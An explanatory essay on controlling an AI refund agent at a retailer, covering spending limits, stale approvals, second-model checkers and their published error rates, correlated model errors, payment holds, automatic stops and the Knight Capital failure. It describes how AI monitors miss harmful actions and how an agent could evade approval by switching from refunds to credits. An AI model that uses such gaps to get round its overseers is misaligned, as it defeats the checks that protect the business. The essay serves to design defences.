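The service must also keep an accurate total when requests arrive together. If the agent sends all five credits at once, five separate checks could each read a total of zero and approve $90. The service must therefore reserve each amount before it reads the total for the next request.

The daily limit is 20% above the retailer's usual $300,000. On the night when a customer posts wording that makes the agent refund anything, the limit's value depends on how the retailer defines a day. Suppose the count restarts at midnight. By 10 p.m. the agent has paid about $275,000, and the wrong refunds push it to the limit shortly before midnight. The count then resets, and the agent can continue until the staff arrive at 6 a.m. without reaching the limit again. The retailer loses about $279,000, compared with $288,000 without the limit.

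A rolling 24-hour total would reach the limit at 11:40 p.m., after $60,000 of wrong refunds, and most later refunds would wait. That is still slow for an agent that pays in seconds, so the retailer will also need hourly limits.

These totals work only if they count every way the agent can give a customer something of value. The agent may have separate tools for refunds, store credit, and membership extensions. If the approval rule names only the refund tool, the agent can use the others without approval. Tallam calls this approval evasion and gives the example of a support agent that replaces one large refund with a series of small credits or a change to the customer's account that is worth money.

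Tallam proposes attaching the approval to the ability to give away value. Every tool that can do so needs the same permission, called "disburse-value", and a person must approve each use of it. The agent then can't avoid approval by switching from refunds to credits. The rule also covers a voucher tool that the retailer adds next year, provided that someone remembers to label it.

Taken literally, though, the rule would send even a $5 voucher to a reviewer, and the retailer would again be reviewing all 5,000 refunds a day. Tallam acknowledges that too many escalations make support worse. The retailer can get most of the benefit by counting whatever the permission covers toward the running totals, and using those totals to decide when a person must approve. It also has to assign a cash value to non-cash items, such as a free year's membership. Tallam argues for the design using worked cases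 and has tested parts of the decision-making software, but leaves a trial with a live agent to others.

### Approvals that go out of date

At 10:00 a reviewer approves a $400 refund for a jacket. At 11:00 the customer's bank reverses the original charge after she disputes it (a chargeback), which returns her $400. At 12:00 the refund service processes the approved refund and sends her another $400. The approval was correct when the reviewer gave it, and the service followed it, but the customer has received $800 for a $400 jacket.

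Whether a customer can receive both a refund and a chargeback depends on the processor and how the customer paid. Adyen's *Can I refund a dispute or chargeback?* says that Adyen blocks refunds once it receives a chargeback. A Stripe refund can fail if the customer disputes the charge while the refund is pending, but Stripe warns that a customer who paid by bank debit may be credited twice. Stripe's *Disputes on a Refunded Transaction FAQ* explains that a dispute can also be filed at almost the same time as a refund, before the bank knows about the refund. No processor can block store credit that the retailer issues itself. The refund service should check for disputes immediately before it pays.

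Bhadane and colleagues' system makes this recheck routine. It distinguishes an approval, which records that someone decided, from an allowance, which is the system's current permission to act. In their example, an AI agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays on record, but the system cancels the allowance and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. If the estimate later falls back to $4,800, the allowance stays cancelled and the system has to decide again.

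In 42 scripted cases, which involved no AI model, 23 proposed actions should not have gone ahead. Rechecks reduced the number of these that took effect from 15 to one.

Rechecking made more work for people. The system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five without rechecks, and it held one harmless action. The cases contained far more changes than a normal day's refunds would, so the retailer shouldn't expect its reviews to triple.

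Bhadane and colleagues say that a system could catch many of the same changes by reapplying its rules just before acting. That would be enough in the jacket example, because if the service reran its five checks at 12:00, it would find the chargeback and stop.

Linking the approval to its reasons matters more when a person relied on something the rules don't cover. Suppose the reviewer approved the refund for the jacket because a photograph showed a torn sleeve, and at 11:00 the customer writes that it was only a loose thread. At noon the refund still passes every rule, so the service will send it back to the reviewer only if the approval is linked to the customer's account of the damage.

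The retailer therefore has to list the facts that can cancel an approval. If the list is too short, the service will pay refunds based on old information. If any change can cancel an approval, reviewers will have to review the same refunds again after irrelevant changes, such as a corrected phone number. In five further test cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five good approvals. The version with a list did neither, although the researchers had written both the list and the events. For refunds, a reasonable list would include the amount, the destination, new messages from the customer, warehouse scans and disputes.

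Some changes will still arrive just after the money leaves. Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time after issuing them, but only from its website, so an employee would have to do it by hand.

### What an approval covers and how long it lasts

The jacket approval should allow one payment of $400, for that jacket, to that card. If the service records only that a reviewer approved a refund for this customer, the agent could use the approval for a different claim, or use it twice. Fatmi's gate ties each permission to a digital fingerprint of the exact action, so any change produces a mismatch. It rejected all 10,000 attempts to use an old permission for something new. The retailer could relax this slightly by letting the agent pay less than the approved amount, so that if the customer agrees to keep the jacket for a $150 refund, the smaller payment doesn't need a second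 review.

An approval should also expire, perhaps at the end of the next working day. Rechecks catch changes that appear in the records, but a reviewer may have relied on information that was never recorded, such as a phone call from the courier about a flooded van. Two weeks later she might decide differently, but without an expiry nobody would know to ask her again.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the service should refuse to pay. Otherwise the most suspicious refunds would go through when reviewers were busiest, and a customer could improve her chances by filing enough claims to keep them busy. Fatmi reports that the gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests of a timeout or an emergency shutdown. Those tests covered software failures and deliberate shutdowns, but not cases where a reviewer was unavailable.

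Refusing to pay shouldn't close the claim, though, because the customer may well be owed the money. When a request expires, the service should pass it to another reviewer and tell the customer that the decision will take longer. The retailer should also count how often requests expire, since the cause is probably too few reviewers.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

Every check so far compares a request with a record. According to Bhadane and colleagues, such checks can establish that evidence is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with the other recorded facts. They can't establish that it is true. In the shoe refund, the service can confirm that the customer sent a photograph, that it came from her account, and that the shoes in it match the ones she bought, if someone or something has identified them. It can't determine whether she or the courier tore the sole, and a stricter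 rule wouldn't help because the order history doesn't contain that information.

The records can also be wrong. If the courier marks a parcel as delivered two weeks before it arrives, the service will treat a valid claim as late every time it checks. The Michigan and Robodebt systems also applied fixed rules consistently, but the rules were faulty. A hard limit is safest when it forbids something that is almost never right, such as refunding more than the customer paid. The more a rule resembles a judgment about whether someone deserves the money, the more the retailer needs to let people challenge the result.

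On the night customers used the persuasive wording, the refund service would reject claims from those who had no order or had already received a refund, and it would hold claims made after the return window had closed. But a customer who bought shoes last week and falsely says they arrived torn would pass all five checks. Stopping that refund requires a person or a system to read the complaint and assess whether it is true.

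## Using a second AI model as the checker

A supervisor used to decide whether a customer whose shoes arrived with a torn sole should get a $60 refund by reviewing her message, her photograph and the returns policy together. The retailer could give that job to a model checker, a second AI model that reviews each refund the agent proposes and allows or stops it before any money moves.

### What a model can judge that a rule cannot

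Many of a company's policies concern the conversation with the customer, which fixed rules handle badly. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that about two-thirds of the requirements in an airline's customer service policy were procedural. For example, the agent might have to show the customer a full summary of the booking and then get her explicit agreement. A program that sees only the proposed booking can't tell whether she agreed, and fixed rules can't cover every way she might say yes.

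The researchers tested a model checker on 50 simulated airline requests, 24 of which the agent should have refused. A request counted as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No checker | Fixed code as the checker | Model as the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

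The fixed code made two of the agents worse because it blocked changes that the policy allowed. With the model checker, all three agents correctly refused all 24 forbidden requests every time. The overall gains were only three to six requests per agent. Some of these gains could be chance, but the combined results support a real improvement. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the checker, the agent failed all 104 attempts at legitimate changes.

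A checker also needs a record of what the agent did. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk with 100 correctly handled cases and 300 that each contained one planted mistake. In 200 of the faulty cases, the mistake left no trace in the agent's reply to the customer. For example, the agent might have paid the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible. A model given only the request and the reply couldn't distinguish these cases from correct ones, and it flagged a third of the correct cases. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct cases.

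These results depend heavily on the model, since a smaller one with the same instructions flagged every correct case. Even the better model caught only 9 of 50 replies in which the agent had promised something it shouldn't have, the kind of mistake that got Air Canada into trouble. 100 correct cases are also too few to rule out a false block rate as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 176 false blocks a day at the retailer.

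### How Anthropic's checker works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed public description of a working model checker. Claude Code immediately allows file reads and searches, which change nothing, and edits to the user's own project, which the user can reverse through version control. It sends most other actions, including system commands and requests to outside services, to the checker.

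The checker starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter go ahead. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This second pass is slower and costs more, but it runs only on flagged actions.

Both passes receive what the user wrote and the exact actions the agent has taken or proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they can't sway the checker toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. When Anthropic left all this material in, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly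 asked for.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops until a person steps in.

A refund desk can copy the two passes, but it has to change what the checker compares. In Claude Code, the user gives the instructions, and the checker determines whether the user authorized an action. At the retailer, the user is the customer, who always wants the refund. Her message is evidence about what happened to the shoes, but the authority to pay her comes from the policy. The checker therefore needs the policy, her message and photograph, and the order records. The refund service should supply those records directly so that the agent can't misreport them.

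The retailer should also send blocked refunds to a person. If the agent looked for another way to satisfy the customer, it might well offer store credit instead. The checker should run after the refund service's own checks and be able to stop a refund, but not to allow one that those checks have denied.

OpenAI has built a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the checker can make mistakes, especially in unusual or adversarial situations, and should complement other protections rather than replace them.

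### How often it is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both passes in March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

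The slower pass removes nearly all the false blocks but also allows some dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it omits any that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a checker to catch.

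OpenAI's published figures are less informative about safety. OpenAI reports that its checker approved 99.1% of the real actions that Codex referred to it, but a checker that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI used partly synthetic test sets for dangerous actions because its employees' sessions contained too few of them.

In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. The comparison left out unflagged sessions, so these figures don't show how likely such harm is in sessions overall. The sessions dated from May and June 2026, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

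An AI model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database was an example of a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. The percentages cover harm scored at 7 or above. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every other severity level it tested.

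The way Anthropic selected the sessions could create such a gap by itself. Suppose 1,000 sessions of each type took place and 10 of each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of those with the checker, including all the harmful ones, the shares of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged. The comparison could also be biased against the checker, because Claude can work for longer without interruption when the checker is used and so has more opportunities to do harm.

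The comparison is still useful alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the checker also did better than people. Both reviewed the same commands in that experiment, so differences in the commands can't explain the result. The checker has probably improved since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the checker with invented cases, and the checker's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

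### The retailer's numbers

If the March rates applied to refunds, the checker would stop 83 of the retailer's 100 wrong refunds a day and block about 20 of the 4,900 correct ones. That would leave 103 blocked refunds for people to review, just under the 105 that one reviewer can handle in a day. The fast filter alone would stop 93 wrong refunds but block 417 correct ones, so the retailer would need five reviewers. Adding the slower pass would let through ten more wrong refunds, worth about $600, but save about $1,200 in reviews.

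Reviewers can also release wrong refunds that the checker blocked. If they release half, in line with the 50% catch rate assumed earlier, the retailer stops about 42 wrong refunds a day instead of 83. Reviewers would probably catch more than half, because about four in five blocked refunds are wrong and the retailer can tell them this.

All of this relies on error rates from coding, which may not carry over to refunds. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a model checker on simulated retail customer service and got much worse results. The checker rejected 83 of the 137 cases that the agent had handled wrongly (61%) and 16 of the 92 that the agent had handled correctly (17%). The agent got more than half of these cases wrong, compared with one in 50 at the retailer, so they may have been unusually difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently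 stress-tested Anthropic's checker on deliberately ambiguous requests and measured a miss rate of 81%. They attribute this rate to a different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figures.

| Error rates used | Wrong refunds stopped (of 100) | Correct refunds blocked (of 4,900) | Cases for people | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, fast filter alone | 93 | 417 | 510 | $1,530 |
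| Coding, both passes | 83 | 20 | 103 | $309 |
| Simulated retail service | 61 | 852 | 913 | $2,739 |

The false block rate affects the cost most because correct refunds outnumber wrong ones 49 to one. At the simulated retail rates, the retailer would need nearly nine reviewers to prevent at most $3,660 in losses. If those reviewers released half the wrong refunds, the checker would cost more than it saved.

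The retailer already sends 350 refunds a day to human reviewers, so it needs the checker only for the other 4,650, of which about 49 are wrong. At the coding rates, the checker would stop 41 of those and 18 correct ones. Reviewers would then have 409 cases a day, just within the 420 that the four of them can handle. At the simulated retail rates, the checker would add about 830 cases, enough for another eight reviewers. The retailer can't know which rates are closer to its own until it has tried the checker on its own refunds.

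### Why two models are not two independent people

Maker-checker relies on the second person noticing what the first one missed. Two AI models have often learned from much of the same text and had similar training, so they may miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

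Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A checker that misunderstands the refund policy in the same way as the agent will approve the mistakes that result.

Newer models still seem to make errors together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

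Suppose the retailer adds a second checker to catch what the first one misses. If each misses a share *m* of the wrong refunds and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then:

**chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

If each checker misses 17% of wrong refunds and their misses are uncorrelated, both would miss about 3 of the 100 wrong refunds. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 11. The second checker would then stop about six more wrong refunds, rather than the 14 the retailer might expect, and would add its own false blocks. The correlation comes from a different task, so the 11 is only an illustration.

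Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote, or better. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the 51 items may be questions on which reasonable people disagree, and complaints about damaged shoes will also raise many questions of that kind.

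Hossain and colleagues found that buying the checker from a different company made almost no difference to how strongly the models' errors were correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same one. Pairing a leading model with a small, freely available one reduced it to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel that mixed both kinds reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, below the 93.3% of the three leading models on their own. On a second set of questions, which were much harder for the leading models, the mixed panel did better. A retailer could reasonably try a smaller model as an additional checker, but it shouldn't assume the model will be useful just because it's different.

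### The same misreading and the same conversation

Shared errors are especially worrying when models misread a rule. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one.

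The retailer's policy allows refunds on "damaged" goods without defining the word. If the agent counts a sole that wore through after three weeks of running as damage, a checker with the same policy may well agree, and both will then approve refunds for every pair of worn-out running shoes. A second model can't settle what the retailer meant, so someone at the retailer has to decide whether wear counts and put the answer in the checker's instructions, preferably with a few examples.

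The two models can also influence each other if they share a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when they saw the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect. The retailer should therefore start a new conversation for each check instead of asking the refund agent whether it is sure.

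Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples, which doesn't show how lenient it is toward actions it has just produced itself. If the retailer's staff invent wrong refunds for a test, they may also leave out the mistakes that AI models tend to share. Anthropic's sample of 52 is small, but it consists of real mistakes by Claude that another copy or version of Claude then had to catch, so the 17% miss rate already reflects some of their shared blind spots.

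### An AI manager in a real shop

Anthropic has tried putting one AI agent in charge of another's discounts and refunds. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius had given away too many discounts and free items. Anthropic then added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

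The manager refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and store credits both cost the shop the full price of the sale.

The ratio of approvals to refusals doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong, since some customers presumably deserved their refunds. The refunds are a worse sign. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager, and noted that the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

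In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The agents also had long conversations, sometimes lasting all night, in which they exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". These conversations are a good argument for not letting a checker chat with the agent it checks.

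Required procedures helped more than the manager did. Before quoting a price and delivery time for a new product, Claudius now had to look up both with its research tools. Its quoted prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. Anthropic lists this requirement among its most effective changes. It made several changes around the same time, including newer models and better tools, so it can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom were trying to trick Claudius for fun, and the models are now about a year old.

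The retailer might require the agent to retrieve the courier's delivery record and compare the photograph with earlier claims before it proposes a refund. The refund service can confirm that the agent took both steps. The checker then has better evidence to judge, even if it is no more capable than the agent's model.

Procedures and a checker may still not be enough on the night when customers discover wording that makes the agent refund any order. Stopping 83% of those refunds would cut the overnight loss from $288,000 to about $49,000, but 83% is an average across many different mistakes, and all 4,800 wrong refunds that night depend on the same one. The checker will probably stop nearly all of them if it detects the false story, but it could approve nearly all of them if it doesn't. The loss would then stay close to $288,000 unless a control that doesn't rely on judging the customer's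 story stops the payments.

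## Delays, rate limits and automatic stops

The retailer can delay sending the money and suspend the agent when the total climbs too fast. These measures can restore the protection that slow human approvals used to give, without slowing the agent's decisions.

### Deciding now and paying later

The agent decides the $60 claim for the damaged shoes in seconds and tells the customer straight away. The refund service records the decision but waits 12 hours before sending anything to the payment processor. During this hold, an employee can cancel the refund by changing one record, and the service repeats its checks just before paying.

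On the night of the loophole, customers start using the persuasive wording at 10 p.m., so with a 12-hour hold the first wrong refund is due to be paid at 10 a.m. When staff arrive at 6 a.m., all 4,800 wrong refunds are still unpaid, and they have four hours to start cancelling them. With a 4-hour hold, half would already have been paid, at a cost of $144,000. The hold has to outlast the longest period when nobody is watching, which at many firms is a weekend.

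Staff also have to separate the wrong refunds from about 1,670 ordinary ones the agent approved the same night. If they can't finish by 10 a.m., they should be able to extend the hold for the whole batch.

At $12,500 an hour, a 12-hour hold means the retailer always owes its customers about $150,000 in refunds the agent has approved. Card refunds often take days to appear on a statement anyway, so many customers won't notice another half day. The retailer can skip the hold when the warehouse has scanned the returned goods, and keep it for claims based mainly on what the customer says.

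The agent has to describe the hold accurately. If it says "We expect to send your $60 by noon tomorrow, after final checks" rather than "your refund is on its way", the retailer can still cancel without breaking a promise. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and a retailer that cancels refunds its agent has confirmed could face similar claims.

### What the retailer can get back

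The retailer has to hold a payment before submitting it to the processor because the retailer loses much of its control afterward. How much it loses depends on the payment method.

| Payment method | What the retailer can do afterward |
|---|---|
| Card refund | Sometimes cancel it for a short time, then ask the customer to pay the money back |
| Instant bank transfer | Ask the customer or the receiving bank for help |
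| Store credit | Cancel whatever the customer hasn't spent |
| The retailer's own gift card | Block the unspent balance, though the customer may have sold the card or given it away |
| Another company's gift card | Ask that company, and assume the money has gone |

For card refunds, the short time depends on the processor, and cancelling 4,800 of them by hand on Stripe's website would be hopeless.

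Bank transfers can leave even less time. The UK's Faster Payments system moves money between banks almost instantly. The receiving bank must then make the money available to the recipient immediately, with exceptions for money laundering and terrorist financing, according to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). UK banks must reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending such transfers. But that protection covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), so a retailer with 5,000 refunds a day wouldn't qualify.

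Store credit is the easiest kind of refund to recover because the retailer keeps the record of the balance. Even if a customer has spent it, the retailer may be able to stop the parcel it paid for. The retailer could therefore let the customer choose between store credit at once and a card refund after the hold.

### How UK banks got some time back

UK banks had a similar problem when transfers became fast, and a change in the law gave them more time for suspicious ones. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require the payer's bank to get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the payer's bank has been able to take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

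The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It can then delay the payment while it contacts the payer or someone else who can help it decide, such as the police. The delay may last only as long as these enquiries require and must end by the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order. A payment ordered on Monday could wait until Friday. The bank would normally have to tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and what it needs from them by the end of Tuesday.

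The FCA expects a bank to have a factual basis for its suspicion, and warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one. Once the bank is satisfied, it must pay immediately instead of using up the four days. If the delay costs the payer interest or a late fee, the bank must cover it, even if it never makes the payment.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what this rule achieved. Before it took effect, the government forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million, nearly all of it from banks having fewer fraud victims to reimburse. The forecast assumed that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would raise a potential fraud alert. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises such forecasts, reviewed this one in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It accepted the estimated savings to business but rated the plan to monitor results as weak. It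 also said the government should have discussed alternatives to the three extra days, so the four-day limit is poor evidence of how long a retailer's hold should be.

Frontier Economics found that monthly losses from these scams were about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, counting Faster Payments scams by the date they happened. But the requirement to reimburse victims had taken effect three weeks before the delay rule, and Frontier attributes at least part of the fall to that requirement. Its evaluation didn't cover the delay rule, and it couldn't isolate the effect of any single policy with the data available.

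When a refund waits for a reviewer, the retailer should still copy two features of the UK rule by telling the customer about the delay and paying as soon as someone has settled the question. The UK rule doesn't allow a hold without suspicion, but the retailer needs its 12-hour hold on ordinary refunds because each refund obtained with the persuasive wording can look normal, and the problem is visible only in the number of them. A retailer should also check whether consumer law sets a deadline for its refunds.

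### An automatic stop at $25,000 an hour

A hold gives people time to find a fault, but only if someone looks for it. An automatic stop suspends the agent's authority when a measured quantity passes a set level. The retailer's agent normally approves $12,500 of refunds an hour, so the retailer sets the level at $25,000 per clock hour. The refund service counts each refund when the agent approves it, because counting payments as they leave the hold would reveal a fault 12 hours late.

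At 10 p.m. the loophole adds 600 wrong refunds an hour, worth $36,000, and the total rises to $48,500 an hour. The time until the stop trips is:

**$25,000 ÷ $48,500 per hour = 0.515 hours, or about 31 minutes**

By then the agent has approved about $18,600 of wrong refunds, compared with $288,000 if it had run until 6 a.m. If the retailer pays refunds immediately, it has lost the $18,600 by the time it detects the problem. With the 12-hour hold, none of that money has been paid out yet.

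The agent must stay suspended until a person restarts it. An hourly cap would block refunds only until the next hour begins, so the agent would approve another $18,600 of wrong refunds in each of the eight hours, or about $148,000 by morning.

A total that resets every clock hour has the same weakness as a daily limit that resets at midnight. If the loophole appears at 10:40 p.m., the total reaches only $24,500 by 11 p.m. and then returns to zero. The stop doesn't trip until 11:31, after about $30,600 of wrong refunds. A rolling total of the last 60 minutes avoids this. It already includes $12,500 of ordinary refunds when the loophole appears, so it reaches $25,000 after $12,500 of wrong refunds, regardless of when the loophole appears.

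With a rolling hour, the retailer can set the level based on how much it would accept losing to a sudden fault. If the stop trips within the first hour of the fault, the wrong refunds will equal the level minus the normal hourly amount of refunds.

| Level for a rolling hour | Time until the loophole trips it | Wrong refunds approved | Genuine rise in refunds that would also trip it |
|---|---|---|---|
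| $18,750 | 10 minutes | $6,250 | 50% |
| $25,000 | 21 minutes | $12,500 | 100% |
| $37,500 | 42 minutes | $25,000 | 200% |

The hourly stop works alongside the rolling 24-hour limit of $360,000 that the refund service already enforces. With the hourly stop alone, someone using the loophole slowly could take $12,000 an hour without triggering it, and would have $96,000 after eight hours. The 24-hour limit would stop them after five hours, at $60,000.

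The retailer should track the number of refunds as well as their total value. If the persuasive wording produced 600 extra vouchers an hour worth $5 each, the hourly total would rise by only $3,000, but the number of refunds would nearly quadruple.

### Errors too small to trip it

Suppose a model update raises the share of wrong refunds from 2% to 3%. The agent makes 50 more mistakes a day, which cost $3,000. If all of those claims should have been refused, the hourly total rises by $125, to $12,625, and the stop never trips. Within a week the extra errors cost $21,000, more than the loophole cost before the stop tripped.

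Lowering the level wouldn't help. Even if requests arrived at random around a steady average, and refund amounts varied by about as much as their average, the hourly total would often move more than $1,000 in either direction, so a $125 rise wouldn't stand out. Someone has to check a sample of individual refunds to find this kind of fault.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has dealt with fast automated errors for longer than retail has. One of the most expensive happened at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

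Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped this function once it had filled an order, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the new program arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code. The eighth ran the old function, which kept buying and selling after it had filled the orders.

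Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had some warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty function. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

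Knight lacked several checks that could have limited the loss. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and it had no procedure for halting the router when its output looked wrong. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block anything. If the holdings grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

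Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router kept trading, the technology team tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

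### Checks before the order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have automated controls. These must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders that fall outside set price or size ranges, either individually or over a short period. A tool that displays trades after they have happened doesn't meet this requirement.

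Brokers also have to review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

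The refund service applies the same kinds of check. It limits each refund, keeps running totals across all refunds and blocks duplicates. It has to run these checks at the last point before the money leaves. Knight had controls earlier in its systems, but the fault arose in the router, after orders had passed those controls.

Refunds differ from trades in ways that affect the design. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and it lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, whereas the retailer may lose the whole amount of a wrong refund. The retailer also has more time to react, because the loophole costs it only $600 a minute, and a person who was awake could stop it by hand.

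Knight's error was also easier to recognise than a refund paid on a false claim. Software could have detected it with certainty by comparing the shares traded with the shares ordered. The closest equivalent for refunds is paying back more than the customer spent, which the refund service already blocks. No similar comparison can show that a customer lied about a torn shoe, so the retailer has to rely on an unusual refund total, which may have an innocent explanation.

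### Stopping the agent by hand

An employee may see a problem before any total reaches its limit, for example by finding the persuasive wording on social media at 10:05 p.m. A manual stop should let her suspend the agent with one button.

The button should revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to send requests to the refund service and any other system that can give away value. Those systems will then reject the agent's requests. This is more reliable than sending the agent a message to stop, because it might misread the message or finish its current task first. The button should also freeze refunds still in the hold and any retries the service has scheduled. Reviewers need separate credentials so they can keep paying urgent claims.

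Everyone who works on refunds should be allowed to stop the agent, including whoever is on call at night. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. For the refund desk, a short list of reasons to stop the agent would be enough, such as a public post explaining how to get free refunds or ten claims in nearly identical words. An unnecessary stop delays some refunds, but a manager who scolds the employee for it makes the next person hesitate.

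### False alarms and waiting customers

Most false alarms will come from surges in legitimate refunds. After a holiday, refunds might triple to $37,500 an hour, and a $25,000 stop would trip within 40 minutes even if the agent made no mistakes. A product recall could have the same effect. The retailer can set higher limits in advance for busy dates. If software instead adjusts the limit based on recent totals, it also needs a fixed maximum, or a slowly growing fault will keep raising the limit.

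At a lower warning level of $18,750, the service could alert the person on call and extend the hold for new refunds to 24 hours. The longer hold gives some protection even if that person is asleep, whereas Knight's 97 emails could help only if somebody read them.

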